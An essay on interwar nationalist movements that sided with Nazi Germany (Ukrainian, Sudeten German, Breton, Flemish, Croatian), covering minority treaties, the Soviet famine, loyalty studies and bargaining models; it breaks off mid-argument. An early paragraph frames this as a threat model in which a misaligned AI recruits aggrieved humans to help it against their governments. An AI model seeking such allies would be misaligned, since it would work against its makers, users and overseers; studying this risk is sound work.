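# Minorities and separatist movements that sided with invaders against their own states

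## National disputes in interwar Europe and the five movements

In the late 1930s and during the Second World War, several nationalist movements in Europe worked with Nazi Germany against the states in which they lived. Sudeten German nationalists helped Hitler break up Czechoslovakia in 1938. Some Flemish and Breton nationalists served the German occupiers of Belgium and France. Ukrainian nationalists hoped that a German war in the east would give them a state, and a Croatian movement received one from Germany and Italy in 1941. The disputes behind these movements were all older than Hitler's government, but the peace settlement of 1919 shaped most of them in the interwar period.

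Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence ask about such alliances because a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, might at first be too weak to achieve them without human help. It might find that help, as Germany did, among people who already have a quarrel with their own government.

### The settlement after 1918

The First World War broke up the Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires, and the victors met in Paris in 1919 to decide what should replace them. Their stated principle was self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own government. Poles got a state on this principle, and Czechs and Slovaks got a shared one. But no border could place every member of a nation in that nation's state. Dalle Mulle's *The Switch* recounts that Halvdan Koht, a Norwegian historian who led a wartime study of the question for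 a peace organisation, had pointed this out in 1917. About three million German speakers ended up in Czechoslovakia, and several million Ukrainians in Poland. Poland rejected proposals for a plebiscite in eastern Galicia, where many of those Ukrainians lived. Allied diplomats recognised the frontier as a fact on 15 March 1923, according to the notes in the US State Department's *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* (1919).

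The victors offered minority rights instead of statehood to peoples who had not gained their own states. President Wilson's draft of January 1919 for the Covenant of the League of Nations, the new international organisation, would have required every new state to treat its minorities as it treated its majority. The delegates had dropped the clause by mid-February. Jewish organisations kept pressing, Polish soldiers shot Jewish civilians at Pinsk, and by the end of April the question was under discussion again. A committee under the British diplomat James Headlam-Morley then drafted a treaty for Poland, which became the template for others. The Polish delegates signed it on 28 June 1919, the same day as the Treaty of Versailles. Czechoslovakia signed its own version on 10 September (*Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Czecho-Slovakia*, His Majesty's Stationery Office,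 1919). Dalle Mulle counts fifteen countries bound by such clauses by 1924.

The Polish text promised all citizens equality before the law and the freedom to use any language in private life, trade, religion and the press. Members of minorities could run their own schools and charities at their own expense. Where they formed a considerable part of the population, the state had to teach their children in their own language at primary school and give them a fair share of public money for education. Poland could not change these terms without the approval of a majority of the League's Council. The rights belonged to individuals, not to the minority as a group. *Sovereignty, Nationalism, and the Quest for Homogeneity in Interwar Europe* (Dalle Mulle, Rodogno and Bieling, 2023) traces this to a fear among statesmen of creating a state within the state.

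Enforcement was weak. A minority could petition the League, but the petition had no legal standing, and a committee of three Council members then dealt directly with the accused government, without the petitioners. Of 950 petitions between 1921 and 1939, League officials accepted 550 for examination. In *Contested Minorities in the ‘New Europe’*, Palko and Foster survey historians' disagreement about what that figure means. Carole Fink argues that officials shielded governments and dismissed all but the most explosive complaints. Christian Raitz von Frentz and Martin Scheuermann find that the League took even poorly connected petitioners seriously, including the Ukrainians in Poland. Scheuermann concedes, however, that the League often put its own prestige and the 1919 borders ahead of relief for petitioners.

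Clemenceau (1919) gave the official reason for limiting the system to central and eastern Europe in *Letter Addressed to M. Paderewski by the President of the Conference*, written to the Polish prime minister, Ignacy Paderewski, and dated 24 June 1919. He argued that the great powers had long asked for such undertakings from any state they created or greatly enlarged, as they had from Serbia and Romania in 1878. He added that Poland owed its independence to Allied sacrifices, and that people who changed rulers would accept their new position more easily if they had guarantees from the start.

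Clemenceau's rule, applied evenly, would have covered western states too. Italy gained German-speaking South Tyrol and France took back Alsace-Lorraine, but neither signed a minorities treaty. The Irish Free State's exemption is the hardest to justify. The state was new and had just come through a civil war, and Protestants made up about a tenth of its people, close to the 12 per cent minority share in Estonia. The powers pressed Estonia into a declaration on minority rights but did not ask Ireland for one.

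Dalle Mulle and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that the great powers saw national minorities as one cause of the war, considered eastern Europeans less civilised and so in need of supervision, and assumed that western Europe had no real minorities. When Lithuania proposed in 1925 that all League members accept the same duties, the French delegate, Henry de Jouvenel, replied that France had no minorities and that one would have to imagine them. As a far-fetched example, he chose a Breton petitioning the League.

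The governments that had signed resented the humiliation of the settlement, while movements in the west resented having no treaty to appeal to. Nationalists did have a recent example of success. The Czech leaders Tomáš Masaryk and Edvard Beneš had spent the war in exile, won over the British Foreign Office with the help of sympathetic historians and journalists, and come home to a state. Irish and Indian delegations travelled to Paris but could not present their claims, because their movements had opposed the eventual winners. Núñez Seixas (2016), in *Unholy Alliances*, describes how later exiles copied the Czech method, opening offices in the great capitals and courting anyone who could carry their case into a foreign ministry, whatever that person's politics. Their approach had some basis in the events of 1919, when a people's chances had depended a great deal on which side its spokesmen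 had backed in the war.

### Minorities, nationalities and kin states

The treaties never properly defined a minority, but referred to people who differed from the majority in race, language or religion. The definition lawyers now cite most often comes from Francesco Capotorti's 1977 study for the United Nations. He defined a minority as a group smaller than the rest of a state's population and not dominant in it, whose members are citizens, differ from the others in ethnicity, religion or language, and share some wish to keep that difference alive. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker prefers to treat a national minority as a political stance in which people publicly claim to belong to a different nation from the dominant one, demand that the state recognise this, and assert rights on that basis. Brubaker's version is useful because it shows that somebody has to make the claim, and that others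 in the same population may reject it.

"Nationality" had two meanings, which contemporaries often mixed up. In the treaties it meant citizenship, so a Ukrainian in Poland legally had only Polish nationality, as a dispatch from the JTA, a Jewish news agency, explained. Nationalists used it to mean a people with a claim to govern itself. Accepting the label "minority" instead meant accepting the existing frontiers and giving up, at least for the time being, the hope of a state. *Home-rule versus non-territorial autonomy* (Núñez Seixas, 2022) shows that Breton, Basque and Catalan leaders disliked the label for this reason. Some used it anyway because the League dealt only with minorities.

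Of the five movements' peoples, the Flemings, the Dutch speakers of northern Belgium, are the hardest to call a minority. They outnumbered the country's French speakers, so they fail the first condition of Capotorti's definition. But French had been the language of power, and moderate Flemish leaders made the same demands as minorities elsewhere in Europe: Dutch in schools, courts and public offices, and equality in the army. Charles Haskins, a Harvard historian advising the American delegation, denied that the Flemings were a minority, because a majority in a democracy can remedy its own grievances. The British expert C. A. Macartney replied in effect, in 1934, that they were a small majority in numbers but a true minority in political position. Dalle Mulle (2025) broadly agrees with Macartney in *The Improbable Minority*.

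Haskins had a point, though. By the late 1930s the Belgian parliament had conceded most of the moderate programme, and schools and administration in Flanders had become largely Dutch-speaking. Ordinary votes had not achieved the radicals' aim of ending Belgium. The term "minority nationalist movement" is therefore slightly forced when applied to the Flemish one. It means an organisation that seeks autonomy, independence or a change of state for a national group, and never the group itself.

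That last restriction applies to every case. Palko and Foster complain that later historians have treated whole populations as a "fifth column", people inside a country who secretly help its enemy, and have overlooked how divided those populations were.

A minority's kin state is a neighbouring state whose majority belongs to the same national group. Germany could be one for the German speakers of Czechoslovakia, although they had been Austrian subjects before 1918. The other movements had no kin state to support them. The closest equivalent for the Flemings was the Netherlands, whose government paid for cultural work but refused to get involved in Flemish politics. Bretons admired Ireland as a fellow Celtic nation, but Ireland was unable to sponsor them. The wider term "outside backer" therefore covers any foreign power that supports a group against its own state, whether or not the two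 share a language or ancestry.

### The five movements

| Movement | Claimed to speak for | State it opposed | What it wanted | First dealings with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), founded 1929 | Ukrainians, with most of its strength in south-eastern Poland | Poland, and the Soviet Union | An independent Ukrainian state | 1920s, when its forerunner, the Ukrainian Military Organisation, worked with German military intelligence |
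| Sudeten German Party (SdP), founded 1933 under another name | German speakers of Czechoslovakia | Czechoslovakia | Autonomy in public; in private, from late 1937, union with Germany | By 1935, when German money helped to pay for its election campaign |
| Breton National Party (PNB), founded 1931 | Bretons | France | A Breton state | During the 1930s; its two main leaders left for Germany in 1939 |
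| Flemish National Union (VNV), founded 1933 | Flemings | Belgium | Union of Flanders with the Netherlands | Early 1937 |
| Ustaša, founded about 1930 by Ante Pavelić | Croats | Yugoslavia | An independent Croatian state | Contacts in Berlin in the early 1930s; Italy and Hungary were its main backers until 1941 |

These movements sided with Germany whether or not a minority treaty protected their group. Ukrainians in Poland and Germans in Czechoslovakia had treaty rights, while Bretons and Flemings had none. Yugoslavia had signed a treaty, but it did not protect Croats because the government counted them as a branch of the nation to which the state belonged. Formal rights of the 1919 kind were evidently not enough to prevent an alliance with Germany, but they were badly enforced, so these cases are weak evidence of what better rights might have done.

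### Before the invasion and after it

Collaboration means deliberate political, administrative or armed service to an invader or occupier. The word took on this sense in October 1940, when Marshal Philippe Pétain, head of the French government at Vichy, met Hitler and then announced that France would collaborate with Germany. *Ideološke osnove kolaboracije v Evropi med drugo svetovno vojno* (Mlakar 2007), a Slovene study of the ideological roots of collaboration, treats occupation as a precondition for it. In its account, the occupier decides whether to permit, invite or demand cooperation, and the Germans allowed the more ambitious forms only where they expected to gain from them.

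That fits Belgium in 1941 well enough, but it does not cover help given before the home state fell. Someone who aids a foreign power in peacetime can still refuse without much risk, and their help may make the attack easier or more likely. After a conquest, the home government can no longer protect anyone, and people collaborate to keep a job, feed a family or limit the damage as well as for political reasons. Service before the invasion is therefore better evidence of what a movement wanted.

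The Sudeten German Party's service to Hitler all came before German troops crossed the border in October 1938. The Flemish National Union worked with Germany both before and after the invasion of Belgium. Its leader, Staf De Clercq, met German officials in the spring of 1937, and from that September the German propaganda ministry paid the party's newspaper 800 Reichsmarks a month. Between late 1939 and May 1940, while Belgium was still neutral, De Clercq held secret talks with an officer of the German armed forces about propaganda and a party militia. The party began to collaborate openly in November 1940, six months after the invasion. By then the head of the German military administration had warned De Clercq that Hitler had decided nothing about Belgium's future, and Dalle Mulle finds that De Clercq committed the party without any guarantee for Flanders in return.

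The early evidence is thinner for the Bretons. In September 1927 Breton, Corsican and Alsatian autonomists founded a joint committee of the national minorities of France, and the French police suspected that Berlin was funding it. Núñez Seixas reports some evidence that a German league campaigning to revise the peace treaties was behind the committee. But this was six years before Hitler took power, and the Breton party that later dealt with the Nazis did not yet exist.

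### Four explanations

Historians and political scientists explain these alliances in four main ways. The explanations can be true together, so scholars mostly argue about which matters most. The first is that people with an existing grievance against their state will take help from its enemies, and Ukrainian nationalism in Poland is the best case for this. The second is that an outside backer's money, protection and threats make a discontented party dangerous, as Germany's did with the Sudeten Germans. The third is that movements already drawn to fascism chose Germany because they admired it, and the strongest evidence for this is the Breton National Party. The fourth is that an occupier can make allies who would not otherwise have come forward by favouring one group over another, as Germany favoured the Flemings in both world wars.

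## The view that grievance makes allies: Ukrainian nationalists

A government that mistreats part of its population gives those people a reason to welcome an invader. If that is enough to produce an alliance, the invader hardly needs money or a shared ideology. Ukrainians are the strongest case, because two states ruled most of them between the wars and both treated them badly, the Soviet Union catastrophically. *Ukrainians in World War II*, a collection of views, puts the argument to its contributors as a question, asking what loyalty Ukrainians owed to either state after Polish and Soviet rule, and whether Germany was not "a logical ally against the common enemy".

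### Polish rule in Galicia and Volhynia

Over five million Ukrainians lived in Poland in the 1930s, making up about 14 per cent of its population. Some three million lived in formerly Austrian Galicia, where Polish rule was stricter, and two million in formerly Russian Volhynia, according to Brightwell, in *Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN)*. Ukrainians were the majority in eastern Galicia and set up an independent republic there in 1918, which Poland destroyed the next year. Many Ukrainians believed afterwards that a hostile power was occupying their country, according to Wróbel (2021) in the *Book Reviews* of *East/West*, a journal of Ukrainian studies. Veterans of the independence wars went underground in the Ukrainian Military Organisation (UVO), which burned Polish estates and assassinated politicians in the early 1920s.

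Moderate Ukrainians gained little from the Polish state. A 1922 act of parliament provided for a Ukrainian university, but the authorities never opened one, and they restricted Ukrainian elementary and secondary schooling, according to *Ukrainians in Interwar Poland, 1918-1939* on the website Volhynia Massacre. Even so, Wróbel finds that by the mid-1920s many Ukrainians had accepted the situation and adapted to it.

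The UVO and several smaller far-right groups merged into the OUN in 1929. Rudling (2011) writes in *The OUN, the UPA and the Holocaust* that its first leaders were war veterans who had failed to win a Ukrainian state between 1917 and 1920, and he classes the organisation as fascist.

In July 1930 fires broke out across eastern Galicia, most of them on Polish farms and estates. On 30 July somebody attacked a postal van near Bibrka, and after a gunfight the police found a dead young man in the uniform of a Ukrainian scouting organisation. Similar incidents rose to fifty-five in August and fell to twenty-two in September. The Polish government blamed a sabotage operation by the UVO and the OUN, and responded with what it called a pacification. For ten weeks police and soldiers went through hundreds of villages, wrecked Ukrainian community centres and libraries, took or smashed property, beat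 people and arrested thousands. Between seven and thirty-five Ukrainians died.

Historians disagree about who started it. Fedyk (2021) records that Ukrainian parties and the OUN at the time presented the sabotage as a popular reaction to government bills on Polish settlement. According to *Pacification of Ukrainians in Eastern Galicia*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Knowledge (XXG), the OUN deliberately provoked reprisals so that Ukrainians who wanted to negotiate with Poland would lose their following.

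Roman Vysots'kyi, whose collection of documents Wróbel reviews, thinks there was no plan behind the fires. The summer was hot and dry, dishonest farmers sometimes burned their produce for the insurance when trade was bad, and some young Ukrainians acted on their own or against the leadership's wishes. The police seldom identified a culprit. Officials nonetheless began publicly blaming an enemy operation after the first six cases of arson, and the mass arrests started before the government announced the pacification. The government faced an election in November, and the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Pacification* likewise describes the pacification as a way to intimidate the opposition before the vote.

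If Vysots'kyi is right, the OUN gained support and prestige by claiming responsibility for fires it had not organised. That is good evidence for the grievance view, because the government punished whole villages for the acts of a few people it could not find, and an organisation barely a year old benefited.

But the OUN did not rely on Polish misconduct alone to win Ukrainian support. Its members murdered the politician Tadeusz Hołówko in 1931 and the interior minister, Bronisław Pieracki, in 1934, and used terror against Ukrainians willing to work within the Polish state. They would hardly have needed to do so if ill-treatment had already won over most Ukrainians.

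### The famine in Soviet Ukraine

Soviet rule was far deadlier. In late 1929 Stalin's government began to force peasants into collective farms, which made it easier to take their grain. When the harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor, officials blamed hoarding and sabotage. They sent agents door to door to confiscate food, livestock and seed, and barred villages that missed their quotas from buying food. A new system of internal passports kept villagers from looking for food elsewhere. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates that the famine killed about seven million people across the Soviet Union, around 40 per cent of them in Ukraine. Between 7.5 and 11.3 per cent of ethnic Ukrainian peasants died.

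Historians have long disputed whether the Soviet government singled out Ukrainians. Soviet registrars kept no usable record of deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues compared provinces. Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain in 1932, the state took more grain from those with more Ukrainians, and a larger share of their people died of hunger. The pattern also held in Russia and Belarus. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine mortality in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower.

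The finding concerns bias, not intent. Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that no known document shows Stalin ordering the starvation of an ethnic group, and that statistics cannot show whether the bias came from Moscow or from local officials. In *The Environmental Economy of the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Mark Tauger, a historian who puts more weight on natural disasters, goes further and accuses Naumenko of misrepresenting the evidence.

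Whom the survivors blamed matters more to the question of loyalty, and the evidence on that is clearer. As early as July 1932, one Soviet official reported that people were openly saying Moscow had taken the grain.

### Partisan camps as a measure of loyalty

Germany overran Soviet Ukraine in 1941, eight years after the worst of the famine, so historians can ask whether the districts hit hardest were the least loyal under occupation. Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, compared famine deaths in 386 districts of Soviet Ukraine, within its 1933 borders, with the political behaviour of people in those districts over the next eight decades.

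For the war years, Rozenas and Zhukov measured opposition to the Red partisans, the pro-Soviet guerrillas who attacked German supply lines. Partisan units rarely left their home districts, and Moscow expected them to live off local resources, so they could not last long without food, shelter and information from villagers. The researchers took the locations of partisan base camps from Soviet military maps and estimated how densely camps lay around each district, using a smoothing bandwidth of 50 kilometres. They then reversed the sign, so that a district with few camps nearby scores high on opposition to the partisans.

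A plain comparison of deaths and camps could mislead, because officials may have been harshest in villages that were already rebellious and would have turned partisans away even without a famine. The researchers therefore used weather to isolate differences in famine deaths that were unrelated to earlier politics. For each district, they measured how far temperature and rainfall in every month of 1931 and 1932 departed from the medians for 1926 to 1930. They combined the resulting 48 possible variables into a single index of bad weather, weighted to best predict famine deaths. A rise of one standard deviation in the index is associated with 2.8 per cent more famine deaths.

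The estimate then takes two steps. The first predicts famine deaths in district $i$ from its weather. The second relates the predicted deaths, instead of the actual ones, to a political outcome $y$:

$$\ln(\text{Famine}_i) = \theta \cdot \text{Weather}_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

$$y_i = \alpha \cdot \widehat{\ln(\text{Famine}_i)} + \text{controls} + u_i$$

The number of interest is $\alpha$. The controls include the province, the pre-famine population, the shares of Ukrainians and Russians, industry, the main crop, the distance to the Russian border, and forest cover, which matters because partisans hid in forests.

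The method assumes that the weather of 1931–32 affected later politics only through the famine. Rozenas and Zhukov tested this on western Ukraine, which had a similar climate but lay outside the Soviet Union until 1939 and had no famine. Bad weather in those years was not associated with later anti-Soviet behaviour there the way it was further east, which is consistent with the famine being the link.

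Rozenas and Zhukov found that doubling famine deaths lowered the density of partisan camps by 0.77 standard deviations, or by 0.35 without the weather instrument. They describe the two estimates as similar in magnitude, but one is more than twice the other, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Naumenko (2018), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, finds that weather explains at most 8.1 per cent of excess deaths, against up to 52 per cent for collectivisation. Rozenas and Zhukov agree that weather did not cause the famine, and their method requires only that bad weather raised deaths more in some districts than in others. But the statistical link between weather and deaths is only slightly stronger than the minimum economists usually require (an F-statistic of 12.4, against a threshold of 10).

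The absence of partisan camps in a district shows that villagers did not help the Soviet side, but not that they served the Germans. Those who refused to feed partisans may have feared German reprisals, had nothing to spare, or wanted both armies to go away. Rozenas and Zhukov themselves say that missing camps are not necessarily evidence of collaboration, although the partisans often took reluctance to help them for disloyalty.

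The timing of the opposition to the partisans counts against another possible explanation, that places that had starved had fewer people and less food to offer. Opposition in the famine districts stood out most strongly in 1941. The effect shrank until 1943 and had reversed by 1944, when partisans met less opposition in these districts than elsewhere. The districts would not have regained their lost population within a year. By 1944, however, the Germans had lost at Stalingrad and Kursk and begun to dismantle factories, and villagers could see that the Soviet police were coming back.

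The reversal recurs over the following decades. The table gives Rozenas and Zhukov's estimates of how much a doubling of famine deaths changed opposition to Moscow, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more opposition.

| Behaviour | Threat of retribution from Moscow | Without the weather instrument | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to Red partisans, 1941–44 | Mostly weak | 0.35 | 0.77 |
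| Votes against the official Soviet candidate, 1946–58 | Strong | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–91 | Mostly weak | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.45 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–14 | Weak | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Protests against President Yanukovych, 2009–13 | Weak | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.50 |

After the war, when ballots were seldom secret, the districts that had starved most cast fewer votes against the regime's candidates than other districts did. They protested more once Soviet power weakened in the late 1980s. Rozenas and Zhukov conclude that mass repression leaves both resentment and fear, and that people act on the resentment when they no longer expect punishment.

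A 2017 survey fits this. In eastern Ukraine, people who had lost relatives in the famine were more hostile to pro-Russian armed groups than their neighbours were, except in towns those groups had recently held for a long time.

German propaganda could in theory have produced the wartime result by reminding people of the famine, but famine was an awkward subject for the Germans, who were themselves searching homes for grain and using hunger as a weapon. Rozenas and Zhukov also report that Red Army soldiers from the famine districts deserted, surrendered or went missing more often, even though German propaganda had mostly not reached them. However, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2023) later found in *Fighting for Tyranny* that soldiers from more repressed places were less likely to shirk.

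The famine made many Ukrainians less willing to help the Soviet side under German occupation, and probably more willing to hope for something from the Germans. One woman recalled that people had been happy to see German troops because they expected to be rescued from the Communists. But the famine did not give these villagers the party, programme and channel to Berlin that the OUN had.

### The OUN's war

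The OUN inherited the UVO's contacts with German intelligence and maintained them through the 1930s. In March 1939, as Germany broke up Czechoslovakia, the country's largely Ukrainian region of Transcarpathia declared independence. Hitler refused to recognise it, an early warning to the OUN that Germany might not support Ukrainian independence, and the region's government had to flee within hours. Less than seven weeks later, the OUN's leader, Andrii Melnyk, wrote to the German foreign minister that the organisation's outlook was closely related to that of the Nazis, and offered to help reorganise eastern Europe.

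Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland that September, and the Soviets took Galicia and Volhynia. Many OUN leaders gathered in the German zone, where the organisation split in 1940, though Rudling dates the split to 1941. Melnyk kept the older, more cautious wing, the OUN-M, while younger radicals followed Stepan Bandera into the OUN-B.

Before attacking the Soviet Union, German military intelligence formed two battalions, Nachtigall ("Nightingale") and Roland, from OUN-B members and sympathisers. The senior Ukrainian in Nachtigall was Roman Shukhevych and its German commander was Theodor Oberländer, according to Defending History's *Yad Vashem on the UPA* (2014). The OUN also passed intelligence to the Germans. The OUN-B cooperated without an agreement about a Ukrainian state. It planned to declare one and leave the Germans to accept it.

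Nachtigall entered Lviv with the German army on 30 June 1941, and that evening Bandera's deputy, Yaroslav Stetsko, proclaimed a Ukrainian state. He spoke in a hall on the market square to between 50 and 200 people, according to Rossoliński-Liebe's *The Act of 30 June 1941, and its 2011 Commemoration in Ukraine* (2011). In the proclamation, he promised close cooperation with Hitler's Germany. Rudling thinks Stetsko modelled it on the Ustaša's declaration in Zagreb that April, hoping Ukraine would gain the same status as Croatia.

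For a few days Germany seemed to have approved the proclamation. Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Proclamation of Ukrainian statehood, 1941* explains that it looked this way because Nachtigall's men wore German uniforms, a German officer had brought greetings to the meeting, and the OUN-B controlled the city's radio station for about three days. Metropolitan Andrei Sheptytsky, the head of the Greek Catholic Church, publicly blessed the new government, and crowds in other towns cheered the proclamation.

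However, much of the Lviv leadership refused to join, partly because nobody knew what Germany intended and partly because the OUN-B had misled them about its relations with the Germans. Sheptytsky soon withdrew his support. The proclamation was popular only while people thought Germany backed it, which suggests that many Ukrainians wanted a state and were prepared to take it from Germany, but is weaker evidence of how many wanted the OUN-B.

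The Germans had not approved the proclamation. They arrested Bandera on 5 July and took Stetsko to Berlin a week later, but waited until mid-September, when they controlled most of Ukraine, to arrest OUN-B members in large numbers. Bandera and Stetsko refused to revoke the proclamation. The Germans later held them in a block for prominent prisoners in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, where conditions were comparatively comfortable.

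### The violence of 1941

The proclamation coincided with a pogrom. Twenty-one months of Soviet rule had left western Ukraine with a new grievance. Soviet officers had arrested, deported and shot people of every nationality, and before fleeing Lviv in June 1941 they murdered between 2,000 and 3,000 prisoners, most of them OUN members and their families. The Germans and OUN-B activists found the bodies, blamed the Jews, and had a new Ukrainian militia drag Jews to the prisons to carry out the corpses. On 1 July, crowds of Ukrainians and Poles joined the militia and German soldiers in beating, robbing, raping and killing Jews, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes in *The Lwów Pogrom of July 1, 1941*.

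In *The Lviv Pogrom of 1941*, Himka argues that the Germans created the conditions for the pogrom and encouraged it. The OUN-B also played a considerable part, for which it had prepared. On 25 June, several days before the prisons were opened, Stetsko wrote to Bandera that the OUN-B was setting up a militia that would help remove the Jews. According to EHRI, a Holocaust research network, OUN-B leaflets in Lviv named Moscow, Poland, the Hungarians and the Jews as enemies to destroy.

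Rudling puts the number of Jews killed in the city at 4,000. The museum says this figure probably includes people whom the Germans shot later in July, and estimates that the pogrom itself killed at least several hundred. At least 58 pogroms took place across western Ukraine, with between 13,000 and 35,000 victims. Rudling also writes that Nachtigall's men carried out mass shootings of Jews near Vinnytsia in July.

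Grievance is an incomplete explanation even where it was real and recent, as it was after the prison murders. Soviet officials had killed the prisoners, and relatives searching for their dead had good reason to hate the Soviet police. But the crowd attacked Jews, and only propaganda and older prejudice could direct that hatred at their Jewish neighbours.

### The insurgent army and the Galicia Division

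After the arrests the OUN-B went underground, though Shukhevych and other members stayed in German uniform until 1943. Germany's defeat at Stalingrad made them reconsider. In the spring of 1943 OUN-B units under Shukhevych and Dmytro Kliachkivskyi took over the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) from its founder, Taras Bulba-Borovets, and killed many of its leaders. Rudling estimates that former policemen in German service made up at least half of the UPA's members for the rest of that year. Others were forced to join. A Soviet report put volunteers at 40 per cent of the ordinary soldiers and described recruiters in the Rivne region threatening men with death.

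The UPA fought Soviet partisans and set out to clear Volhynia and Galicia of Poles. Its units killed whole villages, often with farm tools, and Rudling cites 88,700 documented Polish victims. They also murdered Jews who had survived in hiding. Grzegorz Motyka estimates that they killed one or two thousand, while Himka suggests the number may have been much higher. In *OUN, UPA i zagłada Żydów*, a Polish collection on the OUN, the UPA and the Holocaust, Himka and Rudling note that Ukrainians were the second-largest group of victims, after Poles.

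Some Ukrainians openly joined the German side just as it began to lose. In the spring of 1943, the SS began recruiting volunteers in Galicia for a division of the Waffen-SS, its military branch. Melnyk's wing of the OUN supported the recruitment, while Bandera's opposed it in public. The SS named the division after Galicia rather than Ukraine because Hitler still rejected a Ukrainian state. The Red Army destroyed most of the division near Brody in July 1944.

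### The famine and the OUN in different places

The grievance was worst in Soviet Ukraine, where millions starved, but the alliance was strongest across the border in the Polish-ruled west, where the OUN had most of its strength and there was no famine. Rozenas and Zhukov leave the west out of their main sample for that reason. Their results are the best evidence that ill-treatment weakens loyalty, but they concern people who were mostly beyond the OUN's reach.

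Galicia had grievances against Poland and then against the Soviet occupiers, but neither the Polish pacification nor the Soviet prison murders could have started the alliance with Germany. The UVO was working with German intelligence in the 1920s, before the pacification, and the Germans had formed Nachtigall and Roland before the Soviets killed their prisoners. The loss of the Galician republic in 1919 did come early enough, but that grievance was about who ruled. Better schools or a university would not have satisfied the men who had fought for the republic, though they might have left those men with fewer followers, as the quieter mood of the mid-1920s suggests.

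The organisation was stronger in Poland than in Soviet Ukraine, even though Ukrainians suffered far more under Soviet rule. The Polish pacification killed at most a few dozen people, while the famine killed about three million in Ukraine. But Ukrainians in Poland still had members of parliament, a powerful church and a network of village libraries and community centres. Soviet Ukraine had no such independent institutions, and in the autumn of 1932, as the famine was beginning, the government abandoned its policy of promoting Ukrainian culture and officials. Survivors of the famine learned to show loyalty, and one visitor soon afterwards was astonished at how supportive of the regime the villagers seemed.

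Moderate repression may create more organised enemies for a state than extreme repression does, although two regions are weak evidence for a general rule. Grievance explains fairly well what many Ukrainians felt in 1941, but who had a battalion ready depended on who had been able to organise and whom Germany had chosen to arm.

The OUN-B's later conduct is also hard to explain by grievance. The German arrests of 1941 gave it reason to turn against Germany, and the two sides did clash, with German forces killing about 6 per cent of the UPA and OUN-B leaders in Volhynia. But whenever the UPA's northern command asked for permission to fight the Germans, its superiors refused because they considered the Soviets the greater danger.

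In March 1944 the OUN-B reopened negotiations with the SS. Its negotiator, Ivan Hrynokh, a priest who had been Nachtigall's chaplain, told the SS that it was a mistake to see Bandera's followers as opponents of Germany, and that a protectorate would have satisfied them in 1941. The Germans released Bandera that October, and he resumed working with them.

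## The view that a powerful backer makes allies: the Sudeten Germans

The three million German speakers of Czechoslovakia resented the state from its foundation, but their response changed several times in twenty years. In 1919 nearly all their leaders wanted to leave it. From 1926 several of their parties helped to govern it, and by the summer of 1938 most of them supported a party that took direction from Berlin. A grievance as old as the state cannot explain these changes by itself. Germany's strength and intentions also changed over those years, which makes the Sudeten Germans the best case for the view that minorities turn against their states when a powerful outsider backs them.

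### Jenne's bargaining theory

The political scientist Erin Jenne has published several versions of this view. The strongest is *A bargaining theory of minority demands* (2004), which describes a three-way bargain between a minority, its home state and an outside backer. The minority chooses how much to ask for, from fair hiring through cultural autonomy to secession. If it believes a powerful outsider supports it, it raises its demands even when the government has credibly committed itself to protecting minority rights. It comes to terms with the government, even under heavy repression, if it believes it has no such support. Jenne's test case was the Hungarian minority in Vojvodina, in northern Serbia, which protested in the 1990s but never tried to break away.

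A minority that asks for secession may not expect to get it. Jenne argues in *Ethnic Bargaining* (2007) that when minorities think their bargaining power has grown, they raise their demands to extract larger concessions from the government.

Jenne's earlier paper, *The Impact of Group Fears and Outside Actors on Ethnic Party Demands* (1999), starts from a commitment problem, in which nobody can rely on a promise because the party that made it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. A minority that fears the majority will misuse the state looks for protection outside it, and a foreign power then strengthens or weakens that impulse. The government has more influence on this account, because it can calm a minority by making its promises believable, which on the 2004 account does not work if the backer is strong enough.

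An invented example shows what separates the two. Suppose that a minority's leaders value staying loyal at 40. Siding with the backer is worth 100 to them if the backer wins and −60 if it loses, because the state will then punish them. If $p$ is the backer's chance of winning, they switch sides when

$$100p - 60(1-p) > 40,$$

which means when $p$ is above 62.5 per cent. If the government makes concessions that raise the value of loyalty to 60, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

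The concessions change the leaders' decision only if the backer's chance lies between those two figures. At 80 per cent, siding with the backer is worth 68 on average, so the leaders switch despite the concessions. At 20 per cent it is worth −28, and they stay loyal even if repression has made loyalty worth nothing. Jenne's 2004 claim describes these extremes well, but not the middle range, where a good enough offer keeps the minority loyal. The leaders must also believe the offer. If they see only an even chance that the government will keep its word, loyalty is worth 50 and the threshold rises only to 68.75 per cent.

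The example is cruder than Jenne's theory in that it treats taking sides as a single, irreversible choice. A real party can raise its demands step by step and watch how both governments react.

### How backing can create hostility

Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, in *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War*, built a fuller model in which concessions and foreign support both count. A government that represents group A shares an income $Y$ with a regional group B, which receives $(1-\gamma)Y$. Group B also bears a cost from living under A's rule. That cost depends on the social distance between the groups, $\Delta$, and on A's share of the population, $\alpha$. B's leaders can accept this arrangement or arm for a rebellion, which ends in either a settlement or a war. They rebel if

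$$(1-p_A)^2\,\bigl[\,Y + S + (1-\alpha)\Delta\,\bigr] + M - (1-\gamma)Y > F.$$

$p_A$ is the government's chance of winning and $F$ is the cost of war. $S$ is the economic help the backer promises if B secedes, and $M$ is the money it pays B for fighting, whatever the result. The terms in square brackets are what B gains by winning, which is the whole income, the backer's help and an end to A's rule. The chance of winning is squared because the formula also allows for the cost of arming.

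More foreign help makes rebellion more attractive, as do cheaper weapons, which lower $p_A$. A larger share of the income under the existing arrangement makes it less attractive. A government can therefore offset a backer's promises with its own, as in the invented example.

The model's main novelty is that the distance between the groups can grow:

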